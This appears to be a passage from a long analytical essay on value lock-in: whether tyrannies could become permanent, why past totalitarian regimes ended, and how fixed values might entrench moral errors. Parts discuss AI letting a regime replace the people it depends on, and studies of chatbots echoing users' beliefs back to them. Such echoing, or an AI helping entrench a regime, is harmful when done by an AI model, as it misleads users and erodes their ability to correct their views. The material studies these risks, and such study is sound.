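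Reducing most of the risks would not be enough. If the regime in the third row also faced a risk of 1 in a million a year that it could not reduce, its chance of lasting a million years would drop from 90% to about 33%, and its chance of lasting ten million would be about 1 in 24,000. Eubanks illustrates the problem with computer files. If each copy has a 50% chance of failing in any year, somebody who replaces the failed copies and adds one more every year has a 29% chance of keeping the data for ever. But if there is also a fixed yearly chance of a disaster that destroys every copy at once, the data will eventually be lost. A regime run by many copies of a loyal AI system might have the same weakness if all the copies shared a flaw.

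### What could make the risk fall

If old regimes turned out to collapse less often than young ones, that would not prove that any regime becomes safer with age. Suppose half of all new regimes have a 10% risk of falling each year and the other half 1%, and these risks never change. The average risk is 5.5% at first. After 50 years, nearly all the fragile regimes have gone, and the average risk among the survivors is about 1.1%, though it will never fall below 1%. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of mortality, credits Vaupel and Yashin with showing in 1985 how a mixture of constant risks produces a falling one. Ord makes the same point about a single object whose risk is constant but unknown. The longer it survives, the more reason an observer has to think it was robust all along.

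Uncertainty about the hazard rate is therefore also a reason not to dismiss permanence. Suppose someone is 99% sure that a regime has a 5% risk of ending each decade, but thinks there is a 1% chance that the risk is only 1 in 10 million a year. They should give the regime nearly a 1% chance of lasting a million years. Almost all of that chance comes from the possibility they consider unlikely, so it depends mainly on how likely it is that a regime with such a low hazard rate can exist, and very little on whether the risk in the ordinary case is 5% or 10% a decade.

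A regime might become safer over time. *The precipice* gives two reasons why humanity as a whole could, and both might apply to a tyranny. Some precautions reduce risk in many later periods, so the protection from the same effort every century could accumulate. There may also be only a limited number of new dangers to discover. MacAskill similarly expects the main causes of upheaval to run out, and compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always stops. For example, once there were no major technologies left to invent, no invention could upset the established order.

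Wealth could also help. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, people in a poor society accept dangerous technologies because they badly need the output, while people in a rich one can afford to give up some consumption for safety. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer, the hazard rate falls fast enough to make permanent survival possible. A dictator might reason in the same way, since more luxury would add little, while better security would protect what the dictator already has.

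None of this shows that a regime's risk of losing power would fall quickly enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model catastrophes that destroy civilisation or all its welfare, and a dictator can lose power in many other ways. They also report the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that people have mostly asserted, without a strong defence, that humanity is passing through a temporary period of danger. The same complaint applies to anyone who simply assumes that a tyranny's risk would decline. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson gives a specific reason to doubt it, which is that software doesn't die of old age but still changes and decays.

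A regime might try to avoid new dangers by stopping technological progress. In the simplest version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, stagnation holds the hazard rate at its current level, so catastrophe is eventually certain. But Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, partly because it could stagnate completely. Both claims can be true if stagnation fixes the risk at a very low level. However, a regime that stopped too early might lack the technology to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

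The argument for escape velocity also has to show that rulers could extend their power, not just that they would want to. MacAskill's evidence is mainly about what rulers want. He lists rulers who tried to eliminate rival beliefs, including Pope Innocent III, whose crusade against the Cathars of southern France began in 1209 and killed about 200,000 of them. Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. But eliminating it did not protect the papacy from the Reformation, which began less than two centuries later and lost it much of northern Europe. Many rulers have had decades to secure their future power and failed, so the argument needs a reason why future rulers would succeed. AI might provide one if it could keep a regime's values fixed and replace the people rulers depend on.

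Rulers' motives could also change. MacAskill's *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025) describes a benign version of escape velocity in which a society repeatedly gives itself more time to think. For example, a constitutional convention might spend a month writing a constitution that lasts a year, then use that year to decide whether it needs longer. A commenter, Jacob Watts, replied that the story about a government seems to hold its motives constant and assume that power leads to more power. People who are still deliberating may change their motives, so it is less clear why each period should be longer than the last. Watts added that a series of ever longer constitutions could be a gradual slide into lock-in. His point about motives applies to tyrants too, unless each successive ruler wants the same regime to continue.

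*AGI and Lock-in* points out that if a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 0.1% a year, the chance of this happening within 1,000 years is about 63%. The argument assumes that such stable states exist, so it fails if every regime will always face some substantial risk of falling. If stable states do exist, a free society will probably end up in one unless its yearly chance of doing so falls fast enough.

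## Stable totalitarianism and why past tyrannies ended

No totalitarian regime has yet lasted a century. Nazi Germany lasted 12 years, Communist rule in the Soviet Union lasted 74, and North Korea, founded in 1948, has lasted 78 so far. If such regimes always run a substantial risk of falling, a permanent one is impossible. In *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), Bryan Caplan asks whether these regimes had to be short-lived and concludes that they could have lasted much longer.

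### Totalitarian and authoritarian rule

A totalitarian government seeks control over all of life, including what people believe in private, while an authoritarian one wants to keep power and usually leaves people alone if they stay out of politics. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), the political theorist Hannah Arendt argued that this made totalitarianism a new form of government rather than a harsher version of an old one. Ordinary tyrants use terror to defeat their opponents, but Hitler and Stalin increased it when they had few serious opponents left, because they wanted to destroy people's capacity to act on their own.

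A few years later, the political scientists Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski listed six traits of totalitarian governments: an official ideology, a single mass party usually led by one man, a secret police that terrorises the population, near-monopolies of mass communication and of weapons, and central control of the economy. Caplan uses a similar list, from the historian Richard Pipes, and derives it from the goal of remaking human nature. People don't want to change their behaviour radically, so the regime has to threaten them and carry out enough of its threats to be believed. It also has to suppress rival creeds that might distract them. Control of the economy makes them depend on the state for a living. By Caplan's count, these governments killed more than 100 million civilians, and they needed only a small fraction of that brutality to stay in power.

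Regimes can move between totalitarian and authoritarian rule. Caplan, citing Arendt, says the Nazis tried to control nearly every area of life only in the last years of the war. He also thinks China went from totalitarian to authoritarian after Mao, although the same party stayed in charge. A totalitarian regime can therefore end by falling or by softening into an ordinary dictatorship. Caplan counts both as endings, while most statistics on dictatorships include only falls, which explains much of the apparent conflict between his account and those statistics.

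### Caplan's explanation

Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, and Caplan sees no sign that anything inside the country would have. Hitler's generals favoured a less aggressive foreign policy, so he could have avoided the war that ruined him, and would then probably have ruled for life.

Stalin and Mao ruled for life. Their power was very secure even while millions of their subjects starved, and reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good. Caplan infers that their systems ended because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to sustain them, rather than because of economic failure.

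Caplan thinks senior officials in past totalitarian regimes lost faith in the system mainly because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier, and these officials were the most likely to see this for themselves. Sealing the country off would have protected their faith but left the regime behind its rivals. Caplan also thinks the rulers were careless, since the Soviet leadership could have considered only hardliners for the top job in 1985, and Mao could have killed every colleague suspected of favouring capitalism.

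If this is right, a totalitarian world government would avoid the problem, because its future leaders would have no better society to compare theirs with. It could also stagnate without falling behind a rival. 80,000 Hours reports that Caplan put the risk of perpetual totalitarianism within the next 1,000 years at 5%.

### Five regimes

Germany fits the argument about foreign armies, but Caplan probably overstates how safe Hitler was. In November 1939 a carpenter named Georg Elser hid a bomb in a Munich beer hall, and it exploded 13 minutes after Hitler had left. A group of officers nearly killed him with another bomb in July 1944. Either bomb could have forced the Nazis to find a successor.

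The lost war is also hard to call an accident, since conquest was central to Nazi ideology. Caplan himself explains that totalitarian leaders make disastrous mistakes because one man's quirks can decide the fate of millions, and his subordinates fear that warning him of a disaster will look like disloyalty. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Hitler declared war on the United States. If these regimes are prone to such blunders, their defeats result partly from how they work.

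In the Soviet Union, Nikita Khrushchev kept the basic structure of Stalin's state but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. The leaders who removed him in 1964 stopped public discussion of the party's past crimes, but they did not bring back mass murder. By 1985 they were running short of reliable veterans of the Stalin years and chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, who lost control of his moderate reforms. Gorbachev fits Caplan's explanation well, because he had travelled in Western Europe and toured Canadian farms before he took office.

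The idea that totalitarian rulers lose faith through contact with freer countries fits Stalin's immediate heirs less well. Three weeks after Stalin died, Lavrentiy Beria, who had run his secret police for years, pushed through an amnesty that freed about a million prisoners. It is very unlikely that such contact had cost Beria his faith. Stalin had killed many of his own associates, so the survivors had a selfish reason to end the terror, whatever they thought of life in the West.

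In China, Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had purged twice, won the struggle for power after Mao's death in 1976. Deng visited Japan and Singapore in 1978 and admired much of what he saw, which is the sort of comparison Caplan has in mind. He let households farm for themselves and moved towards a market economy. But the party has kept its monopoly on power, so China remained a dictatorship after totalitarian rule ended.

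Levitsky and Way (2022) judge in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* that the Khmer Rouge recklessly provoked a war with Vietnam, whose army then overthrew them. Vietnam was itself a Communist dictatorship, so a neighbour can end a tyranny without being rich or free. Caplan expects that a world divided among a few totalitarian states would be more stable than the twentieth century. Those states could still destroy one another, though the winner might be no better than the loser.

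North Korea is the hardest case for Caplan. Power passed from Kim Il Sung to his son in 1994 and to his grandson in 2011, and neither heir softened the regime as Khrushchev or Deng did. The grandson, Kim Jong Un, reportedly went to school in Switzerland, a much richer and freer country. But his family's position, and perhaps its safety, depended on the regime, so he had less reason to reform it than a party official would have had. Caplan gives North Korea as an example of a "hermit kingdom", which should last longer by cutting itself off but eventually be overwhelmed by its neighbours. South Korea's economy has grown far larger than the North's, but the North has nuclear weapons and Chinese support, and its regime has survived.

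### Other causes of instability

*AGI and Lock-in* gives a wider list of reasons why governments have not been stable, under four overlapping headings. One is foreign intervention, which includes invasions, such as the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire when it was about a century old, and subtler pressure. For example, Japan almost gave up guns while it was isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

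New people replace the leaders of a dictatorship and, more gradually, the voters of a democracy as they age and die. New technologies and ways of organising society can also favour new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread.

The fourth heading is coups and rebellions. Finnveden and colleagues divide these into two kinds. In the first, people the state depends on, such as soldiers, take part or stand aside. The second kind succeeds even though the state's supporters resist. Few rebellions succeed without some help from inside. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) point out in *After Putin* that when huge crowds take to the streets, the security forces usually decide the outcome, by refusing to protect the leader or by removing him.

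Finnveden and colleagues do not claim their list is complete, and it has no separate heading for rulers who lose the will to rule. In a passage from *Nineteen Eighty-Four* that Caplan quotes, Orwell writes that a ruling group can fall through conquest, popular revolt, a discontented middle group or its own loss of confidence, and that the deciding factor is ultimately the rulers' own state of mind.

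### How long dictatorships last

Totalitarian regimes are too few for statistics, so most of the numbers come from dictatorships in general. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz identify 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They define a regime by the rules, written or unwritten, that determine which group supplies the leaders and who influences them. One regime can therefore have several rulers in succession, and one dictatorship can replace another.

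The median regime lasted 14 years. Military regimes and "personalist" ones, in which one man controls policy and appointments, had a median of only eight. About 13% of military regimes fell each year, compared with about 2% of monarchies. Individual rulers lasted about seven years on average before they were removed, and the regime survived their removal about half the time.

By these standards, Hitler's 12 years were ordinary and Soviet rule was exceptionally long. But no type of regime comes close to permanence. A monarchy with a constant 2% annual risk of ending would have a 13% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. To have even odds of lasting a million years, its annual risk would have to be about 29,000 times lower.

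Geddes and colleagues also found that coups, uprisings, insurgencies and invasions ended more than 80% of the personalist regimes that collapsed, and more than 60% of the dominant-party regimes that did. Fewer than one in five of the regimes that fell by force gave way to democracy, and often another dictatorship took over.

Two other data sets go further back. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* covers more than 2,000 regimes of all kinds from 1789 to 2016, and finds that they ended most often through coups or changes guided by the people in power. Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse, compiled the Mortality of States data set on premodern states. In a 2023 analysis that drew on it, Kemp and several colleagues found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its formation and then levelled off. A state can survive many changes of regime,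 so this finding is only weak evidence of how long a tyranny would last, but it counts against any general rule that political orders become more stable with age.

### When the ruler dies

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) conclude in *When Dictators Die* that a dictator's death seldom puts the whole regime in danger, although Caplan's cases might suggest that it usually does. Their summary of the research for Good Authority, *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (2016), covers all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in place a year later in 87% of cases and five years later in 76%. When rulers left in other ways, such as through coups, revolts or term limits, 43% of regimes survived the first year and 32% survived five.

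This comparison makes a ruler's death look safer for the regime than it is, because people who launch a coup or a revolt are often trying to bring down the regime too. A ruler who dies in office leaves behind officials who chose to support him and want to keep their privileges. Comparing regimes whose ruler has just died with regimes in an ordinary year is more informative. If regimes with a median life of 14 years faced a constant risk of falling, about 5% would fall within one year and 22% within five. After a ruler's death, 13% fell within one year and 24% within five.

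On this rough comparison, a ruler's death makes the regime more likely to fall in the following year but adds little to the risk over five years. The real effect is probably somewhat larger, because the rulers who died had been in power for 16 years on average, so their regimes were presumably sturdier than most. According to Good Authority, 22% of highly personalised dictatorships, where one man dominated, collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6% of those with a strong party or other institutions.

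*AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg that seems to weaken Caplan's case even further. Sandberg estimated that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years, because most dictators lose power before old age would end their rule. Caplan thought there was an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if he had never aged, according to 80,000 Hours.

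Sandberg's average could hide a few very long reigns. Suppose nine out of ten dictators would lose power at the same time even if they never aged, and the tenth would rule for another 40 years. The average gain would be four years, but anyone worried about permanent tyranny should care mostly about the tenth dictator.

Some evidence suggests that long-serving rulers leave power differently from others. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied autocrats, other than monarchs, who had held power for at least 20 years since the Cold War. Death in office was their most common exit, at 31%, followed by revolts at 24%, while coups removed only 10%. Among the personalist rulers in this group, 40% died in office, rising to 50% among those aged 65 or over. The two longest-serving Soviet leaders, Stalin and Leonid Brezhnev, also died in office, while rivals ousted Georgy Malenkov after about two years and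 Khrushchev after nine.

Even so, an unageing Stalin would probably not have ruled for ever. Caplan's 80% chance that he would have stayed in power for the seven decades since his death implies about a 0.3% risk of losing power each year. By comparison, about 5% of ruling monarchs are removed each year, and monarchs are the safest type of autocrat in the data that Geddes and colleagues use. Even if Stalin's risk had stayed at an optimistic 0.3%, he would have had only about a 4% chance of ruling for a thousand years.

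### Whether this refutes Caplan

These statistics weaken the idea that regimes fall because their rulers die, but Caplan's main claim is that heirs change what a regime does. By Geddes and colleagues' definition, Khrushchev and Deng both led regimes that had survived. Levitsky and Way, who start from the same data, date the Soviet regime from 1917 to 1991 and the Chinese one from 1949 onwards. The two cases of softening that Caplan relies on most would therefore count as regime survival, so a survival rate of 87% is compatible with heirs abandoning totalitarian rule every time.

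Trouble over succession can also bring down a ruler who is still alive. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz describe how Hosni Mubarak's plan to hand Egypt to his son helped cause the elite unrest that contributed to the 2011 revolution. In Zimbabwe, the army removed Robert Mugabe because he seemed to be preparing to hand the presidency to his wife. A data set that records only how each ruler was removed would list these cases as a revolt and a coup, so the statistics probably understate how much succession matters.

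Caplan also expects ordinary dictatorships to handle succession better than totalitarian ones. Many ordinary dictatorships are reasonably prosperous, so their officials can visit richer countries without losing much faith in the system at home. The finding that most dictatorships survive a ruler's death roughly fits his prediction. It would count against him only if totalitarian regimes had also stayed totalitarian after such deaths, and North Korea is the one clear example.

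A better comparison group might be regimes born in violent social revolutions, which tried to remake society by force. *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* counts 20 such regimes, including the Soviet Union, Maoist China and the Khmer Rouge, among the 355 autocracies since 1900. Of the revolutionary regimes, 71% lasted 30 years or more, compared with 19% of the other autocracies. Their yearly rate of breakdown was barely a fifth that of the others. *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*, by Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, presents the same finding for 1900 to 2015.

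Levitsky and Way trace this durability to the wars that revolutions provoke. Radical policies make enemies at home and abroad, and the resulting conflict sometimes destroys the regime early, as in Cambodia. If the regime survives, the conflict leaves it with united leaders, an army loyal to the party and no organised rivals. Only two of the 20 revolutionary regimes, in Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau, fell to the military, and Stalin faced no challenge from the army even after he purged 90% of its top officers.

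This supports Caplan's view that such regimes can be very secure, but suggests a different reason they soften. If their unity comes from having fought and feared the same enemies, it may weaken once the founding generation dies, regardless of what its successors have seen abroad. The Soviet leadership's shortage of reliable Stalin-era veterans in 1985 fits both explanations.

The group is still an imperfect sample of totalitarian regimes. It includes Mexico, whose ruling party was authoritarian but hardly totalitarian for most of its 85 years in power. It leaves out North Korea, and it excludes Nazi Germany because the Nazis came to power through existing institutions.

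### What the record can support

The first premise of the argument about AI, that past tyrannies ended through a few recurring causes, describes the record well. Invasions, coups, revolts and rulers who chose to change course account for most of the endings in these studies, and deaths and disputed successions often helped bring these about. Caplan's narrower explanation is that heirs lose faith because they have seen something better. This fits Gorbachev and Deng, but it is doubtful for Stalin's immediate heirs and fails for Kim Jong Un.

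But a tyrant who removed the most common cause might gain little. Suppose five independent causes each give a regime a 1% chance of ending every year. The regime would last about 20 years on average. If it eliminated four of the causes, it would still last only about 100. Sandberg's small figure for ageing probably reflects the same effect, since someone who survives one danger is still exposed to the rest. A permanent regime would have to deal with every danger, including any that nobody has identified yet.

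The record is also too short to show how low a regime's annual risk of falling can go. A regime with a 4% chance of falling each year has about a 4% chance of lasting as long as North Korea has, so North Korea might have been lucky. Its 78 years are also consistent with an annual risk of one in a million. Including other totalitarian regimes adds less evidence than their number suggests, because their fates were connected. Caplan treats the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as roughly one observation. Of the 11 revolutionary regimes on Levitsky and Way's list that had ended, four did so in 1990 or 1991.

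All of these regimes also had neighbours. The Tokugawa shoguns, who took power in Japan in 1603 and closed most of the country to foreigners in the 1630s, were more isolated from theirs than most rulers. Their rule was not totalitarian, but it lasted more than 250 years. It collapsed in 1868, 15 years after American ships arrived. Nobody has yet ruled the whole world, so we have no historical evidence of how long a tyranny would last without a foreign power to attack it or a freer country for its heirs to visit.

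## Bad values entrenched without a tyrant

Tyrannies have fallen because somebody wanted them to fall, such as a foreign power, a rival general, a crowd or a disillusioned heir. A bad social order would be much more secure, and would not need a tyrant to defend it, if nobody with the power to change it wanted to. Slavery was in roughly this position for most of recorded history. The historian Matthew Wyman-McCarthy writes in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (2023) that most eighteenth-century Britons who thought about the Atlantic slave trade at all took it for an unalterable fact.

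Suppose Britain had acquired a technology in 1750 that fixed people's values and passed them on unchanged to their children. Nobody would have had to impose it. Merchants, clergymen and landowners might have adopted it gladly to protect against moral decline. The people they enslaved would have kept resisting, but lock-in only requires that the powerful have fixed values. Parliament would never have voted to abolish slavery, and its members would have had clear consciences. If slave owners had also used the technology on the people they enslaved, there would have been no dissent.

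The worry is that we are in the same position as the Britons of 1750. The argument runs as follows.

1. Our values probably contain grave errors.
2. Correcting such errors takes open disagreement and new generations.
3. A technology that fixed values would stop the correction.
4. So fixing our values now would probably preserve grave errors for good.

### The case for moral error

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams gives two reasons to believe the first premise. One is that nearly every past society did something monstrous that many of its members thought right. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice, yet they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams adds that the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right. His own parents grew up when Americans took racial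 segregation for granted, so his generation is probably not the first.

The second reason is that there are so many ways to go wrong. Someone might consider 15 practices, such as how their country treats prisoners, farm animals and the world's poor, and be 95% confident about each one that it is not a moral catastrophe. If the 15 judgements are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95^15, or about 46%. Some errors also exclude each other, which lowers the chance further. For example, a country cannot punish criminals both too harshly and too leniently. If all 15 errors excluded one another, the chance of avoiding them all would be only 25%.

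If all 15 judgements instead followed from one principle that was 95% likely to be right, the chance of avoiding every error would rise to 95%. Some of the errors Williams counts are also factual, such as false beliefs about what is healthy for children, and a society with fixed values could still correct those. On the other hand, Williams thinks a full list would be much longer than 15. The 46% is only an illustration, but it is hard to see how anyone could be confident that a society had made no grave error.

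Williams assumes moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. People who reject it can still make the argument if they define moral errors as the values we would give up after learning more and thinking longer. The philosopher Michael Huemer reads the same history more hopefully, as progress towards objectively correct values. But the blog post *Moral Catastrophes and Progress* (2020) points out that if people are still improving, they are probably still doing terrible things they cannot yet recognise as wrong.

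### How slavery ended

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill's main example of moral correction is the abolition of slavery. The Quaker Benjamin Lay saw slavery in Barbados in the 1720s and spent years staging public scenes to shame slave owners, while his contemporaries mocked him. An organised campaign began in London only in the late 1780s. Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833. If Britons had fixed their values in 1750, they would have done so when nearly everyone still thought Lay a crank for opposing slavery.

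MacAskill argues that abolition was not inevitable, relying heavily on the historian Christopher Brown. In Brown's account, as Wyman-McCarthy summarises it, the American Revolution made slavery a live political question in Britain. Various groups then found the cause useful, including evangelicals who wanted to make piety fashionable and Quakers who wanted to strengthen their identity as a denomination. Brown stresses how unusual the moment was, while MacAskill stresses activists' choices. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Brown called abolition "very unlikely" given the world of the eighteenth century, but added that nobody can prove or disprove this. Abolition spread around the world in essentially a single wave, so historians have no independent cases to compare.

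The best-known opposing view comes from the historian Eric Williams, who argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery because its West Indian colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were gaining ground. Research in the 1970s refuted the claim about profits, and Brown knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who abandoned slavery because it had become unprofitable. Brown concedes that historians have not settled how abolition was connected to the Industrial Revolution, which began in Britain at about the same time. But he rejects the idea that growing wealth made people kinder, since the richest nations of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery. He also doubts that machines would have made slaves useless, because owners have kept them as soldiers, officials and household servants, and for sexual exploitation.

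The Crooked Timber post *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* complains that MacAskill singles out Lay for credit in ending slavery and never mentions Abraham Lincoln or Toussaint Louverture, a leader of the Haitian Revolution. The post attributes the end of slavery to revolution, war and payments to slave owners. This objection exposes a gap in the third premise. The rebels in Haiti did not win by persuading their owners, so the owners would have lost even if their values had been fixed. A technology that fixes values preserves a social order only if the people who approve of that order also keep their power.

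The argument against locking in values does not depend on abolition having been a matter of luck. If abolition was bound to come, locking in British values in 1750 would have prevented an almost certain improvement. Lock-in would have done less harm if abolition was a fluke, because slavery might have lasted anyway.

It matters whether values tend to get better or worse when people leave them open. Suppose a society's values have a 54% chance of containing a grave error. If the society locks them in, the chance stays at 54%. If it leaves them open, and later generations have a 30% chance of correcting an error and a 10% chance of corrupting sound values, the chance of ending up with a grave error falls to about 42%. But if the chance of correction is 10% and the chance of corruption is 30%, it rises to 62%, and the society would have done better to lock in the values it had. Abolition itself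 had mixed results, since European powers later used the fight against slavery as an excuse for colonising Africa.

### Whether reflection leads to the same values

Moral realists have a reason to expect improvement. If there are moral truths and careful thought can discover them, people who start with very different values should come to agree, much as astronomers in different countries agree about the orbit of Mars. A bolder version is that it hardly matters who holds power, because even a dictator would eventually work out what was right. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill found that a surprising number of people who read drafts of Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) believed this. The book *Moral Teleology* defends a related claim, that certain mechanisms consistently push societies towards moral improvement.

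Some evidence suggests that people's values are converging. People with very different worldviews value health, wealth and autonomy, and surveys show that societies tend to become more secular and more tolerant of self-expression as they industrialise. Moorhouse and MacAskill are unconvinced. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them and still ultimately want different things. People also conform under pressure. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after intense pressure from the US government. And people have done very little moral reflection so far, so values that are similar now may diverge after much more of it.

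The Forethought essay also argues that convergence is doubtful whether or not moral realism is true. If realism is true, the correct morality might seem so alien that people who discovered it would not want to follow it. If believing it would force them to act on it, they might prefer not to find out. If realism is false, there is no obvious reason why different people would reach the same values through reflection. This is a good reply to the claim that it doesn't matter who holds power, but a weaker objection to the modest hope that reflection improves values more often than it damages them.

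Even the realist's reply does not justify fixing values early, because reflection can correct values only while they can still change. If the slave owners of 1750 had fixed their values, they could have found no fault in any argument against slavery and still kept their slaves.

### People built to approve

A generation could also make its values permanent by designing the next one to share them, without changing any living person's mind. MacAskill thinks people may eventually be able to choose the preferences of their children and of the AI systems they make. In his Forethought essay, he cites the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them. Moral progress may work the same way. If so, a generation that chose its successors' values would end that progress, even in a democracy.

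Adults might also make their own values permanent. MacAskill imagines a believer who chooses unshakeable certainty that their religion is true, and communities that pressure their members to adopt an unshakeable abhorrence of racism or communism. If people could have done this in 1750, the socially approved choice might have been an unshakeable respect for property rights, including the right to own slaves.

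Suppose the planters of the West Indies had created workers who loved their work and never wished for anything else. These workers would not obviously have been harmed. If a good life consists of pleasure or satisfied desires, they would have had good lives. The planters' design also would not have made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. It does not arise for a free person whom the planters altered to enjoy slavery, because that person had other wishes and lost them.

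Someone who thinks the workers' lives were bad for them could say that things like knowledge, friendship with equals and control over one's own life are good for people whether or not they want them. Many philosophers reject this view of welfare. It may be easier to argue that the planters wronged the workers by creating people to use as tools, even if this didn't make the workers worse off.

Parents and evolution have shaped everyone's values, so the workers' approval is not worthless merely because somebody else shaped theirs. But a child who grows up in a strict sect may be miserable and leave, whereas the planters could have built workers who would approve of their lives even while being beaten. On any theory of welfare, their approval would be no evidence that they were being treated well. This is a serious problem for moral correction. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that slaves,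 women and persecuted minorities helped to end their own mistreatment by protesting against it. Chickens cannot protest, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. Minds designed to enjoy servitude could speak, but they would say they were happy instead of protesting.

### Values that competition selects

Values could also become permanent without anyone designing or even wanting them. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson says MacAskill confuses two processes. In the first, an immortal power takes over the world and enforces its values for ever. Hanson doubts this will happen, partly because firms, cities and nations can also outlive any person, and their values often change. In the second, many independent groups compete in a stable environment until the values that spread best become the most common.

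Competition of this kind can entrench a practice that most people dislike. If slave labour were cheaper than free labour, planters who freed their slaves would lose business to those who did not, and slavery would spread whatever the planters felt about it. If free labour were cheaper, the same process would end slavery, so the result would depend on relative cost rather than on whether slavery was wrong.

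MacAskill wants to limit such competition so that humanity has time to reflect before it settles on any values. Hanson thinks this is dangerous, because a central power strong enough to limit competition could easily entrench its own values. He guesses that values would converge much faster under such a power than under free competition. He also expects any civilisation from Earth to face alien competitors within about a billion years, so even a world government could not count on lasting for ever.

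Hanson also objects to the second premise, because he doubts that deliberation by experts has ever changed values much. In *Moral Progress Is Not Like STEM Progress*, he compares moral change with statistics. A statistical test can usually be traced to the researchers who developed it, but Hanson does not think moral thinkers have earned the same credit for moral change. Growing wealth is one alternative explanation. In *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), a dialogue on Scott Alexander's blog, one character compares morality to clothing, arguing that ornate clothes went out of fashion once industry had made them affordable, not because anyone had discovered that plain ones were objectively correct.

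If Hanson is right, leaving values open to change is less valuable than MacAskill thinks, because the forces that change values have little to do with whether they are true. Past trends in values also might not continue. Liberal values may have spread because they suited industrial economies, and Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that this advantage could disappear once human labour has no economic value.

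Abolition suggests that argument and power can work together. A small group in London persuaded much of the British public, and the British government and navy then pressed other countries to stop trading in slaves. Argument did not persuade most of those countries, but Britain would not have begun pressing them without the campaign at home.

### Feedback between chatbots and their users

Researchers have begun to study whether chatbots entrench their users' beliefs, though nobody has a technology that makes people's values permanent. *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, by Tianyi Qiu, Zhonghao He and colleagues, describes a possible mechanism. People tell a chatbot what they believe, its developers train the next version on such conversations, and the new version repeats the beliefs to its users. The users take this for independent confirmation, so they count their own opinions twice and grow more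 confident without new evidence. The paper also uses a model of mutual trust to show when a group settles on a falsehood.

To simulate this, the researchers had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. In every round, these simulated people consulted an apparent expert, played by the same model, that knew only what they believed. On all four topics, which included population decline and the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions eventually clustered near one extreme. However, the simulated people could not check their opinions against the world, so the result shows what feedback could do when nothing opposes it.

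The researchers also examined WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's GPT models over a year. They measured the diversity of the ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. This diversity fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. They also found that new versions reduced diversity on all six measures among the most active 1% of users, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

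Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence, because something else might have changed on the same dates. The messages are also an imperfect guide to belief, since people may ask a chatbot about fewer moral questions without holding fewer moral views.

Later experiments suggest that chatbots can change people's views as well as confirm them. *DeliberationBench* (2026) tested 4,088 Americans and found that conversations with language models shifted their beliefs in much the same way as deliberative polls, in which citizens study and discuss an issue together. Unlike the polls, the conversations did not reduce partisan polarisation. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found, in an experiment with 83 people, that participants changed their opinions more when a chatbot consistently argued against them.

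Double counting may be partly fixable too. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes models trained to account for where reports come from. In a simulated loop where people passed on the AI's own reports without adding evidence, this training cut three measures of error by 65% to 91% on average.

Personal assistants might also slow moral change by holding people to their past values. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model this in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. At each step, a user's values move a fraction w of the way towards the values that best suit current conditions, and a fraction α towards the assistant's picture of the user. That picture catches up with the user at a rate λ. If conditions change at a steady speed v, the user's values end up lagging behind the best-suited values by v(α + λ)/(λw). With the model's default values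 of 0.1 for α and λ and 0.05 for w, the lag is 40v, twice what it would be without the assistant. Users in the model also keep trusting an assistant that agrees with them, even when both are out of date.

The model uses no data from real people, and values count as better in it the more closely they fit current conditions. By that standard, a Briton in 1750 might have done best by accepting slavery. The model therefore shows how an assistant could delay both good and bad changes in values.

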